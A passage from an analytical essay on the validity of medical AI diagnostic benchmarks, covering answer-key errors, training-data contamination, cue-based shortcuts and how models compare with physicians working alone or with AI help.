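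One invalid question in 50 is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05% to 10.6%. If 10% of the questions were invalid, a random sample of 50 would still contain one or none about 3% of the time. The benchmark scores models on about 1,900 text questions, so anywhere from one to about 200 could be invalid. One would have no noticeable effect on a model's score, but 200 could easily have an effect larger than the gap between two leading models.

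A more precise estimate requires checking many more questions. Reviewers would have to check about 150 and find nothing wrong to be reasonably sure that fewer than 2% are invalid. They would need to check about 750 to measure a rate of 2% to within one percentage point. These calculations also assume that reviewers notice every fault. If the two physicians would have spotted only half of the invalid questions, the upper limit on the share of invalid questions in CPC-Bench would be about 20%.

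### Using models to find suspect answers

Checking a random sample of answers gives an estimate of how many are wrong but finds few of the errors, so researchers increasingly use models to choose which answers physicians should review. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve models 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks, including MedQA. All twelve disagreed with the key on 107 questions, and on 94 of those at least eight models chose the same answer. The key may be wrong on these questions, or models trained on similar text may share a mistake.

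They then had a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, audit 612 of the questions. These flags remained after a second review:

| Questions | Checked | Flagged | Flagged as plainly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 65 | 18 |
| Leading models disagree | 445 | 60 | 4 |
| Answered correctly by all twelve | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 125 flagged questions, 63 were flagged as ambiguous, 37 as having another defensible answer, 22 as having a plainly wrong answer and three as having an outdated one. No clinician has confirmed these flags, but if they are right, most of the questions need rewriting or a second accepted answer rather than a new key. Removing all 125 raised the models' scores by two to three points and hardly changed their ranking.

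The auditor flagged none of the 60 questions checked from the 1,448 that all twelve models answered correctly, but this is only mildly reassuring. Even if the auditor missed no errors in those 60, the rate across all 1,448 could still be about 5%, or about 70 flags. And if a wrong answer is common in the text that models learn from, the twelve models and the auditor may all treat it as correct.

Audits of this kind tend to raise scores. Reviewers look mostly at questions where the models disagreed with the key, so they can restore points that models lost unfairly but rarely take away points that models gained by matching a wrong answer. The Med-Gemini figures suggest that models can gain many points this way. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, avoided some of this bias by having experts review both the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly and 20 that all 21 models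 got right. It removed two questions and withheld 19 for revision. The reviewers came from the group that wrote the benchmark, so they may have been reluctant to fault a colleague's question.

Repeated audits can also pull the key towards the answers of the model used to flag errors. Suppose a key of 1,000 answers is entirely correct, and two models each get 90% of the questions right. The builders use one model to generate arguments against the key wherever its answer differs, and the reviewers adopt 20 of its 100 wrong answers. Its score rises to 92%. If the other model had answered 15 of those 20 questions correctly, its score falls to 88.5%. The audit has created a gap of 3.5 points between two equally accurate models.

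Physicians can limit this drift by answering each disputed question before they see the key or the model's answer, as most of those who worked with Ye and colleagues did. It also helps to flag questions with a model from a company whose models the benchmark doesn't test, and to report scores on both the old and new keys.

Adding some randomly chosen unflagged questions to those the physicians review would also guard against missed errors. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 questions, and the physicians reject the key on 30% of the flagged questions and 5% of the unflagged ones they review. The key then has about 30 wrong answers among the flagged questions and about 45 among the other 900, so auditing only the flagged questions would miss more than half of the errors.

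## Whether a model has seen the case or is using cues in the question

Even when the answer key is correct and the grader is accurate, a model can name the right diagnosis without working it out from the patient's findings. It may have read the answer during training or picked up hints from the way the question is written. Researchers can check for both, but most of the checks are weaker than they look.

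### How a published case gets into the training data

The answers to the NEJM's case records are available on the open web, even though the journal charges for the records. Nori and colleagues barred the physicians in their study from using search engines because the physicians could have found the cases online. They also accept that developers may have trained some models on the cases in some form.

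Research papers about the cases spread the answers further. The free preprint by Brodeur and colleagues lists three case numbers with their final diagnoses and quotes long passages about the tests that led to the diagnosis in others. OpenAlex, a free index of research papers, includes some of the case presentations, so Buckley and colleagues had to block each case's own entry before Dr. CaBot, their AI discussant, searched a copy of the index. This doesn't block later articles about the same patient.

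Doctors also write about the cases in letters, blogs and lecture slides. A web page that gives only a case record's title and the diagnosis may be enough to reveal the answer to a model trained on it, because the title already describes the patient, as in "A 36-year-old man with abdominal pain, fever, and hypoxemia".

A model trained on a case hasn't necessarily memorized it. It may retain nothing from a page that appeared once among trillions of words. It may also have learned something it can apply to other patients, as a doctor might after reading about a rare infection in a journal. The score is misleading only if the model recalls the answer for this particular patient. Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers usually look for signs of recall in the scores.

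### Comparing older and newer cases

The most common check compares a model's accuracy on cases published before and after its training cutoff, the date its main training data ends. Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview, which has a cutoff of October 2023, on 143 NEJM cases published from 2021 to September 2024. The model's list of diagnoses included the right one in 79.8% of the cases from before the cutoff and 73.5% of those from after it, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.59).

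The percentages fit 87 of 109 older cases and 25 of 34 newer ones, which together give the reported 78.3% of 143. With only 34 newer cases, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 23 points to a rise of about 10, so the study can't rule out a large effect of memorization.

Even the observed gap of six points could hide a good deal of recall, because the model would have solved most of the recalled cases anyway. If *r* is the share of older cases whose answers it remembers, and it would solve 73.5% of the rest, then:

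score on older cases = *r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.735

This equals 79.8% when *r* is about 0.24, so the results are what we would expect if o1-preview remembered the answers to about a quarter of the older cases. We would also often see these results if it remembered none.

A larger study would help, but it would need roughly 290 cases on each side of the cutoff to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%. The journal publishes about 37 diagnostic cases a year, so collecting enough cases after the cutoff would take nearly eight years, and the model would no longer be in use by then.

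The comparison also assumes that the older and newer cases are equally hard. A simple check is to run an earlier model, whose training ended before either set appeared, on the same cases. Suppose the tested model scores 80% on both sets, while the earlier model scores 50% on the older cases and 60% on the newer ones. The newer cases are then probably easier, and the tested model may have done as well on the older ones partly because it remembered them.

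The training cutoff only roughly separates cases a model has seen from cases it hasn't. Commentary on a case accumulates over years, so the training data may contain almost as little about a case published a month before the cutoff as about one published a month after. Developers also continue to train a model after its main training ends, and may use newer text.

For these reasons, the score on the newer cases is more useful than the lack of a significant difference. o1-preview scored 73.5% on them, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 87%. The estimate is imprecise, but it makes it very unlikely that most of the model's success came from memory.

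Buckley and colleagues made the same comparison for the models they tested on CPC-Bench and found similar performance on newer cases. They give o3's cutoff as May 31, 2024, and their cases end in February 2025. At the journal's usual rate, that leaves only about 28 diagnostic cases that o3 couldn't have seen in its main training.

### Held-back, private and unreleased cases

For SDBench, Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 most recent cases, from 2024 and 2025, and didn't run their system on them until they had finished designing it. This guards against tuning the system to the test cases, but it guards against memorization only if the cases were published after the model's training cutoff. Nori and colleagues describe the 56 in a caption as "provably outside the training corpora", but in the main text they say only that the majority appeared after the models' cutoffs. Any cases published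 in the first five months of 2024 predate the o3 cutoff that Buckley and colleagues give.

The AI systems tended to do better on these 56 recent cases than on all 304. This is weak evidence against memorization, which should have the opposite effect, although the recent cases may have been easier. There is better evidence that memorization doesn't explain the gains from MAI-DxO, the simulated panel of doctors. Nori and colleagues compared each model with and without the panel, and the model's training data was the same both times.

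One version of MAI-DxO had to answer from the opening abstract alone. Comparing that version's scores on old and new cases might reveal memorization better than the full test does. One abstract describes a man in Argentina with a hematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) of 56.9%. Few other texts would contain that combination of details, so a model that had memorized the case might recognize it, while a model that hadn't would have little information to base a diagnosis on.

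Keeping a test set private offers less protection when its cases are already public. The full version of CPC-Bench is private, which hides its multiple-choice questions. But its differential diagnosis task uses case presentations and diagnoses published in a journal, so both could be in a model's training data.

The six landmark cases are much less likely to have been in the models' training data, because researchers have kept them unpublished since the 1990s. GPT-4 scored a median of 92% on them and o1-preview 97%, so models can do very well on cases they weren't trained on. But these scores can't be used to work out how much memory adds on the NEJM cases, because the six include no exceedingly rare diseases and their rubric also gives credit for reasoning. o1 also did well on the Boston emergency department records, which are private.

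When a benchmark is kept secret, outsiders can't check its answer key. The secrecy also weakens with use, because researchers usually have to send a company the vignettes to test its model, and they then depend on the company not to keep them for training.

### Hints in the vignette and the answer options

Even if a case was not in its training data, a model can do better by using cues that it is a teaching case. Suppose a patient's findings are ten times as likely with a rare disease as with a common one. If the common disease is 200 times as frequent in a clinic, the probability of the rare one is 10 / (10 + 200), or about 5%. If a journal prints equal numbers of both, the probability is 10 / (10 + 1), or about 91%, so the rare disease becomes the best answer for the same patient.

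Teaching cases also usually have a single diagnosis that explains nearly everything, so a test-taker can reject any disease that leaves a major finding unexplained. Incidental details help too. If a vignette mentions that a man with a cough keeps parrots, the parrots are probably a clue to the diagnosis, whereas most parrot owners who see a doctor about a cough have an ordinary infection. Deleting the normal findings from CPC-Bench cases barely lowered scores, but this removed only one kind of hint, and the telling details in a case are usually abnormal or unusual.

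Multiple-choice questions also contain hints. The right option is often the longest, because its writer has added qualifications to prevent objections. *MedQA-MM* (2026) measured the effect of such hints in six sets of questions about medical images. Evening out the length of the options in 306 questions lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. Rewording wrong options that stood out, for example because they contained words like "always", lowered it by 3.5 points in another 101 questions.

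Models can also use cues from the answer options as a group. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models saw only the options. The models beat the baseline in 11 of 12 tests, by as much as 33 percentage points.

The order of the options also matters, since some models favour a particular letter or position. The instructions can affect the choice too. Lasik and colleagues found that models tended to choose whichever letter appeared as the sample answer in an earlier team's instructions. After they removed the sample and, where possible, restricted the output to valid answers, the average score of Meditron3-70B, a medical model, rose from 16.8% to 55.8%. Some of the improvement probably came from fixing badly formatted answers. Under the old instructions, another model had scored 2.4% on an English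 version of a five-option exam, where guessing would have earned about 20%.

Most of the diagnostic tasks built on the NEJM conferences require a model to write out its own diagnosis instead of choosing from options, so the only hints available are those in the vignette.

### Taking away the image

A question meant to test image reading should be nearly impossible to answer without the image. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested six models with and without the images on questions from the NEJM and JAMA, another medical journal. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 80.9% on the NEJM questions with the images and 67.6% without them. Scores on the JAMA questions changed less. *NeuroQA* (2026) cites a study in which leading models kept 70% to 99% of their accuracy on medical image questions after the images were removed.

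This shows that GPT-5's 80.9% is a poor measure of how well it reads images. It doesn't show that the models cheated, because a question that comes with a patient's history may be answerable from the history, and a good doctor might answer it that way too. The 230 NEJM Image Challenges that come without a vignette would make a cleaner test. Without the image, only the five options remain, so any score clearly above 20% would have to come from hints in the options or from memory.

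Benchmark builders can reduce these shortcuts, but removing them all is hard. *NeuroQA* asks about three-dimensional brain scans. Its builders balanced the yes and no answers, spread the correct options evenly across positions and removed question templates whose answers were too predictable. Answering without the scans still scored 49.4%, compared with 39.5% for guessing. A model that scores about 50% may therefore not be using the scans, even though its score is close to the 48.9% that clinicians averaged on a sample of 100 questions.

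*MedQA-MM* also includes a set of 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts, on which models scored 5.2% without the image, well below the score normally expected from guessing. The builders may have kept mainly questions that the tested models got wrong without the image, or the models may have declined to answer. A different model could therefore score higher without using any new shortcut.

### Replacing the right option with "none of the other answers"

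Another experiment keeps the patient's story but replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers". *None of the Others* (2025) introduced this technique to separate reasoning from memorization. A program makes the replacement after screening out questions where it would make no sense, such as those that already have an "all of the above" option.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied it to 100 MedQA questions. A clinician checked the altered versions and confirmed that "none" was now correct in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions, reasoning step by step. Lasik and colleagues made the same change on a far larger scale, as one of four alterations to Polish medical exams, and tested 21 models. These are some of the results, with the Polish figures taken from the specialist exam for doctors and dentists:

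| Exam | Model | Original questions | "None" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| MedQA | o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| MedQA | Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |
| Polish specialist exam | Qwen3.5-122B | 74.2% | 39.1% |
| Polish specialist exam | Llama-3.3-70B | 60.9% | 8.7% |
| Polish specialist exam | MediPhi-Instruct | 30.2% | 58.6% |

Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same medical reasoning, so a model that reasons should score the same on both. They take the drops in score as a sign that models match patterns instead.

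There are other possible explanations for the falls in accuracy. A model can answer the original question with partial knowledge because it only has to choose the best option. To answer the altered one, it must be confident enough to reject every specific answer, which doctors might also find harder. Neither team gave the altered questions to doctors, so we don't know how much of the fall is specific to models.

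Some models also seem to avoid "none of the above" regardless of the question. The Polish exams have five options, so random guessing would score 20%, but Llama-3.3-70B scored 8.7%, less than half of that. Lack of knowledge alone wouldn't push a score below chance. The model may have learned from ordinary exams that this option is usually wrong.

MediPhi-Instruct, a small medical model, did the opposite and favoured "none", so its score nearly doubled on the altered Polish questions. Because "none" was the correct answer to all of them, a program that always chose it would have scored 100%. The test would be fairer if "none" replaced a wrong option in half of the questions.

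*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) replaced wrong options as well as right ones with "none of the above" in general-knowledge questions. Accuracy fell from 63.2% to 28.5% when "none of the above" was the correct answer, and extra training raised it to 57.7%. Unless the training simply taught the models to prefer that option, most of the fall came from unfamiliarity with the format.

Memorization doesn't obviously explain the falls. If a model had memorized "reassurance" as the answer to a question, the absence of that option would be good evidence for choosing "none".

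Lasik and colleagues tested directly for memorization with a quiz on whether a model recognizes the original wording of a question among altered versions. They ran it on 200 questions from each of three years of exams. For Llama-3.3-70B, the estimated share of familiar questions was about 18% for 2015 and between 13.5% and 18% for 2026. The model is older than the 2026 exam, so unless that exam reused old questions, the 2026 figure is mostly false positives. The 2015 figure is hardly any higher, which suggests that the model also remembered few of the 2015 questions.

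The experiment is better evidence about reliability than about memorization. The five options in a test question normally include the right answer, but the diagnoses suggested for a patient may not, so a useful assistant has to notice when none of them fits. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, both trained to reason at length, coped much better than Llama-3.3-70B. Lasik and colleagues tested no flagship commercial models, so their results don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

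### Changing the question in other ways

*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (2026) describes a broader set of alterations. For each model, the researchers keep only the MedQA questions it answers correctly at first. They tell the model that more than one option may be right, then alter the question with one of six tools. One tool negates the correct option. Another adds three sentences of misleading context, such as a suggestion that a wrong answer is common.

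Researchers start from questions the model answered correctly to separate weak reasoning from missing knowledge, but some of those answers will have been lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and guesses among four options on the other 30, getting about 77 or 78 right in total. If it is asked the questions it got right again, unchanged, and guesses afresh where it doesn't know the answer, it will get only about 93% of them right. Researchers should therefore repeat the unaltered questions as well and count only the additional failures on the altered ones.

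The most direct test for case records would be to change the facts so that a different diagnosis becomes correct. If the patient in a published case caught a fungal infection while exploring caves, the altered vignette could remove the caves, add a relative with tuberculosis and change the test results to match. A model that still named the fungus would probably be recalling the published case or overlooking the changes, and its answers to similar cases that had never been published would help to distinguish between the two. Physicians would first have to agree on the new diagnosis, because the altered case is invented and no biopsy could confirm it.

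## Comparing models with physicians on the same cases

A model's score of 80% on hard cases would be remarkable if good doctors scored 30%, but ordinary if they scored 85%. Researchers therefore often report a physician baseline, which is how physicians score on the same cases. Doctors' time is expensive, so most baselines involve compromises, and the usual compromises tend to lower the doctors' scores.

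### What a fair baseline needs

Doctors and models should answer the same questions about the same patients, with the same information and in the same format. If the model lists ten diagnoses and the doctor lists three, the model has more chances to be right. Even with equal information, doctors can be at a disadvantage when both get only written notes, because doctors normally rely on seeing and hearing the patient, which a text-only model never does.

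The right specialty for the physicians depends on what the comparison is for. A rheumatologist may see a rare muscle disease several times a year, while a family doctor may never see it. If a hospital would normally call in a rheumatologist, the model has to match the rheumatologist. For a patient who lives hours away from any specialist, the family doctor is the fairer comparison.

Doctors should also have their usual reference tools, since looking things up is part of the job. With published cases, a search may turn up the answer, a problem that unpublished cases avoid.

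The same people should grade the models' and physicians' answers, with the two sets mixed together and the graders unaware of who wrote each answer. If one team accepts "bacterial endocarditis" and another insists on the name of the organism, a model graded by the first team will score higher than doctors graded by the second, even if their answers are identical. Hiding the source takes some work because graders can easily recognize a model's long, tidy lists.

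A baseline also needs enough doctors. Testing two doctors on 500 cases measures those two precisely but gives little evidence of how other doctors would perform.

### SDBench in 2025

For the 2025 preprint, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the US and the UK, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The physicians started from the same short abstracts as the models and questioned the same gatekeeper through a chat window, with no limit on time or tests. They were not allowed to use search engines, language models or other online sources.

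On average, each physician completed 36 cases and spent 11.8 minutes on each, asking 6.6 questions and ordering 7.2 tests. These were the main results:

| Test-taker | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

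All three versions of MAI-DxO in the table were built on o3, which already scored 78.6% without the panel. The panel's clearest benefit with o3 was therefore the lower cost. The gain to 81.9% was not statistically significant, although the gain to 85.5% was.

The physicians worked on only the 56 most recent cases, while the table's AI scores cover all 304. This difference probably doesn't favour the AI systems, since they tended to do better on those 56. Chance can't explain the gap, because the margin of error would be only about ten percentage points even if the physicians' 764 diagnoses carried no more information than one answer per case. The most accurate physician scored 41%, lower than GPT-4o.

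The more serious problem is that the physicians had to do specialists' work. In practice, a family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to an oncologist to identify it. In SDBench, the family doctor had to order the specialist tests and name the disease, and got no credit for a good referral. A doctor who correctly suspected lymphoma but couldn't identify the type might well get a 3 out of 5, which counts as wrong.

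The physicians may also have hurried, because the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible.

The cost comparison has a similar weakness. Dividing the average cost by the accuracy gives about $14,900 per correct diagnosis for the physicians and $3,000 for MAI-DxO with a budget. But a case in SDBench ends with the first diagnosis, right or wrong, so these figures leave out the later costs of either approach. A real patient with the wrong diagnosis goes on to have more tests or the wrong treatment, and a referral adds the specialist's costs.

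### The authors' defence

Nori and colleagues accept most of this. They call their physician figures a "first-order approximation" and say they chose generalists because the cases cover so many fields.

Their main defence is that no one person can master all of medicine, which is why it is divided into specialties, whereas a single model has a generalist's breadth and much of a specialist's depth. They think it unrealistic to expect any one doctor to solve the whole range of NEJM cases, and ask whether researchers should compare models with individual physicians or with a hospital's whole team.

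This is a good argument that the models can do something no individual doctor can, but it doesn't show that they do better than the care these patients would normally get. A hospital doesn't ask one generalist to solve such a case alone. Nori and colleagues make a stronger case when they point to remote and poorly resourced areas, where one generalist may be the only doctor available, though even there the doctor would usually have a textbook or a phone.

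Testing a whole team would be expensive, but the discussants' published diagnoses provide an expert baseline. Researchers could give a model the same presentation the discussant worked from, ask it for one diagnosis and have physicians grade both answers without knowing the source of each. The comparison would slightly favour the discussants, because they may be able to guess a case's specialty from being invited to discuss it.

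### What changed in the Science version

The version that *Science* published in October 2026 addresses the lack of reference tools by including physicians who could use textbooks and internet searches. According to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), these physicians scored 36% on the NEJM cases, compared with 22% for generalists without reference material and 83% for MAI-DxO. The paper also includes a test on records of patients admitted through American emergency departments, in which MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

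The new baseline changes the headline claim considerably. The preprint described its system as four times as accurate as generalists, while Reuters described the published one as more than twice as accurate as general physicians, which fits the comparison with the 36%. If the physicians with and without reference tools were equally able, the tools closed 14 points of a 61-point gap. Some of that gain could come from physicians finding the published case, unless the researchers blocked it. Either way, a 47-point gap remains, so the ban on reference tools explains only a small part of the physicians' low score.

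Oddly, the headline accuracy fell from 85.5% to 83% while the underlying models improved. The 85.5% came from combining several panels, so the two figures may describe different configurations. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch's coverage, reports that the best results came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It attributes much of the improvement to the stronger models, with the panel adding a further gain.

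The published comparison again used primary care doctors and general internists working alone, so it still leaves out specialists and teams. Dominic King, who leads health at Microsoft AI, told TechCrunch that the biggest problem in healthcare is the growing gap between demand for medical expertise and its supply. That gap is a reason to care how a model compares with a generalist, but a hospital that already has specialists needs a different comparison.

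MAI-DxO leads physicians by 33 points on the emergency admissions, compared with 47 points on the NEJM cases for physicians with reference tools. The physicians did better on the hospital records than on the NEJM cases, while MAI-DxO did slightly worse. We would expect this if rare diseases account for much of the model's advantage, since generalists know least about them. The two sets also differ in how the cases were written, so this comparison can't establish why the gap is smaller.

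### Reusing earlier physicians' scores

Brodeur and colleagues took their physician scores from earlier studies for most of their experiments. Reusing scores saves money and lets researchers compare a new model with far more doctors than they could recruit themselves. The drawback is that the doctors' answers and the model's are usually graded at different times, often by different people.

The risk of reusing physicians' earlier answers depends on the task. One experiment reused estimates from 553 practitioners, who had given the probability of disease before and after a test in five primary care cases. Researchers compared these numbers with reference probabilities, so there was no grader whose standards could change, and reusing the estimates does almost no harm.

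Brodeur and colleagues report that the clinicians' estimates varied much more than those of GPT-4 or o1-preview, but this finding is easy to misread because the two spreads measure different things. The clinicians' spread shows how much 553 people differ from one another, while each model's spread shows how much its own answers vary when it is asked the same question 100 times. A single doctor asked repeatedly might also give much the same answer each time.

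Reusing physicians' scores from an earlier study gives weaker evidence when grading requires judgement. On the NEJM Healer cases, o1-preview got a perfect R-IDEA score for its written reasoning in 78 of 80 responses, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians and 16 of 72 for residents. Two physicians graded o1-preview's responses for the new study, while the doctors' scores came from the earlier one. The two graders saw only the model's responses, so they presumably knew that a model had written them. R-IDEA also rewards full explanations, which busy doctors often leave out but a model can easily produce.

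The biggest gap was on the Grey Matters management cases, where the median score was 89% for o1-preview and 34% for physicians using conventional resources. After adjusting for differences between cases, Brodeur and colleagues estimated o1-preview's lead at 48 points (95% confidence interval 38 to 59). The interval accounts for chance variation but not for a change in how strictly graders applied the rubric. If the new graders were ten points more generous, the true lead would be about 38 points. More generous grading is therefore very unlikely to explain the whole gap, though part of it may come from long answers scoring higher under the rubric.

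Time pressure may also have lowered the physicians' scores. The 46 with conventional resources completed 197 cases, an average of about 4.3 out of five, which suggests that some ran out of time. A doctor in a hurry writes down fewer considerations and loses points for each one left out.

Researchers could measure the change in grading standards with little effort by putting 40 of the old physician answers in the same format as the model's and having the new graders mark both sets together. If the old answers got about the same scores as before, the reused baseline would be much more convincing.

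### The emergency department experiment

The emergency department experiment avoids most of these problems. Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected 80 patients who had come to Beth Israel Deaconess over two weeks and been admitted to general medicine or intensive care, and the final analysis covers 76 of them. GPT-4o, o1 and two attending internists used the same text from the record to list possible diagnoses for each patient at three stages. Two other internists graded the lists, which all had the same format and at most five diagnoses.

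The table gives the share of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one:

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right for 51 patients, Physician 1 for 42 and Physician 2 for 38. At admission, o1 was right for only two more patients than Physician 1. Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission.

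The study tested only two physicians, so its results are weak evidence about doctors in general. Physician 1 beat Physician 2 by five to nine points at each stage, so individual ability clearly matters. At triage, o1 led Physician 1 by about 12 points. A third doctor who beat Physician 1 by as much as Physician 1 beat Physician 2 would have cut that lead by almost half. Testing more doctors, rather than adding more patients, would solve this problem.

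The two graders had also set the reference diagnoses using each patient's whole record, so they had far more information than any test-taker. But those diagnoses still depend largely on what the treating doctors concluded and wrote in the notes.

This matters most at admission, because the text for that stage included the admitting doctor's own assessment and plan. A test-taker could score well by repeating that assessment if it later turned out to be right, which may be why the scores were so close by then. The triage results are more informative, although the triage notes also included the nurse's presumptive diagnosis.

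The blinding worked well for the second grader and slightly less well for the first. The first grader answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and correctly named the source for 15.2%. Both percentages appear to refer to all the lists, in which case this grader guessed on about 16% and was right more than 90% of the time. Those lists must have contained clues to their source. The second grader guessed on fewer than 6% and was right slightly more than half the time. Since the two graders settled their disagreements together, any bias is probably small.

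The physicians were internists, which suits patients who were later admitted to a medical ward. Emergency physicians would have been a better comparison at triage, but they might not have scored higher, because their main task at that stage is to decide how urgent the case is and what to do first. Brodeur and colleagues make a similar point and call the experiment a proof of concept.

The study also did not score the doctors who treated these patients. Their working diagnoses were in the notes, so the researchers could have put them in the same format and graded them with the rest. Those doctors are the most realistic baseline because they had seen the patients. They would also have had an unfair advantage, because the later notes used to set the reference diagnosis built on what they had written.

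The first version of the paper had "superhuman performance" in its title, and the *Science* version has only "performance". The data support the more modest title. o1 gave better second opinions from written notes than the two internists it was compared with, most clearly when there was little information.

### AMIE and the same doctors with and without help

All these studies compare a model with a doctor. In practice, a doctor is more likely to use the model, so some other studies measure how well doctors do with a model's help.

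In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) compared AMIE, a Google model tuned for diagnosis, with 20 clinicians on 302 NEJM conference cases. Two clinicians read each case, and each first wrote a list of diagnoses without help. Both then revised their lists using search engines and standard medical resources, and one of them, chosen at random, could also use AMIE.

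AMIE alone had the correct diagnosis in its top ten in 59.1% of cases, compared with 33.6% for the unaided clinicians. The clinicians reached 44.4% with search and 51.7% with both search and AMIE.

This design is better than a single unaided baseline because it separates the benefit of the model from the benefit of looking things up. AMIE was 25 points ahead of unaided doctors but only about 15 points ahead of doctors with their normal tools. The doctors' gain from reference tools is close to the 14 points in the published SDBench comparison, although the tasks were different.

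The clinicians were general internists, so the study, like SDBench, doesn't show how the model compares with specialists. AMIE is also an old system now. Brodeur and colleagues reused the study's physician scores for 101 of the cases and found that o1-preview had higher top-1 and top-10 accuracy than the physicians.

The clinicians who used AMIE did worse than AMIE alone. They could have copied its list and scored about 59%, but they kept some of their own wrong answers or dropped some of its right ones.

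### The two trials by Goh and colleagues

Goh and colleagues found a much larger shortfall in their 2024 trial, which used the six unpublished landmark cases. Advisory Board's *Doctors vs. AI* (2024) reports that 26 attending physicians and 24 residents took part. Half could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources, and the other half could use only the latter. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the estimated benefit was two points (95% confidence interval, −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

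The trial compared two ways of using GPT-4. To score the model alone, the researchers gave it the full case and a carefully written prompt. The physicians used it however they liked and were given no training. Someone who uses it like a search engine, asking only one narrow question about a drug, won't prompt it to suggest a different diagnosis.

In their 2025 trial, Goh and colleagues tested 92 physicians on the Grey Matters cases and got nearly the opposite result. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 41%, compared with 34% for those without, and the adjusted difference of 6.5 points was statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 42%, about the same as the physicians who used it. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which may account for some of the improvement.

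The tasks may explain why the trials' results differed, because it is much easier to accept an addition than a correction. A doctor who has already settled on one disease often has to give it up to benefit from the model on a diagnosis. On the management cases, a doctor could keep the original plan and add GPT-4's useful suggestions, since extra recommendations carried no penalty.

### Newer trials

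How the doctor and the model work together also seems to matter. Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 clinicians use a version of GPT designed for collaboration. The clinician and the model assessed each case independently, and the model then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the model's opinion first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% with conventional resources. The model alone scored 90%.

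Together, these studies allow a rough comparison of how much of the model's advantage reached the doctors who used it:

share of the gap closed = (physicians with model − physicians without) / (model alone − physicians without)

| Study | Physicians without the model | Physicians with the model | Model alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
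| Goh and colleagues, management | 34% | 41% | 42% | 88% |
| McDuff and colleagues | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Everett and colleagues, model first | 75% | 85% | 90% | 67% |
| Everett and colleagues, model second | 75% | 82% | 90% | 47% |

In every row, the physicians without the model could use conventional resources. The shares are imprecise, especially in the second row, where the whole gap is only eight points. But they vary too much for a model's score when working alone to be a useful guide to how well physicians will do with it.

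A doctor who follows the model more readily will also follow it when it is wrong, so closing more of the gap isn't always safer. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed training in AI. One group got ChatGPT's advice unaltered, and the other got advice with errors planted in three of the six cases. The first group averaged 84.9% and the second 73.3%.

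### Why a solo score doesn't predict the combined score

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 50 of 100 patients correctly and a model diagnoses 80. They are both right about 45 patients. The model alone is right about 35, the doctor alone is right about five, and both are wrong about the other 15. If the doctor always chooses between the two answers, then:

combined score = 45 + 35*s* + 5*k*

Here *s* is how often the doctor switches to the model's answer when only the model is right, and *k* is how often the doctor keeps the original answer when only the doctor is right.

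A sceptical doctor who switches 20% of the time and never abandons a correct answer scores 57. A more trusting one who switches 80% of the time and keeps 60% of the correct answers scores 76. A doctor who always copies the model scores 80, and one who chooses perfectly scores 85. The model scores 80 alone in every case, so its solo score doesn't predict which of these results to expect.

A less accurate model could even be more helpful. Suppose a second model is right about only 70 patients, 40 of whom the doctor also gets right. If its explanations are so good that the doctor adopts 80% of its 30 additional correct answers and keeps nine of the ten that only the doctor got right, the combined score is 40 + 24 + 9 = 73. That is 16 points more than the sceptical doctor scored with the stronger model.

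The formula leaves out some of what happens in real use. A doctor may never ask the model the right question, or may omit the finding that would have led it to the answer. In conversation, the doctor and the model can also reach a diagnosis that neither would have made alone.

Nobody has tested physicians using o1-preview on the Grey Matters cases. If they closed the same share of the gap as in Goh and colleagues' management trial, they would score about 82%. If they closed the smaller share seen in the diagnosis trial, they would score about 40%, only slightly above the 34% that physicians scored without a model.

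## From teaching cases to ordinary patients

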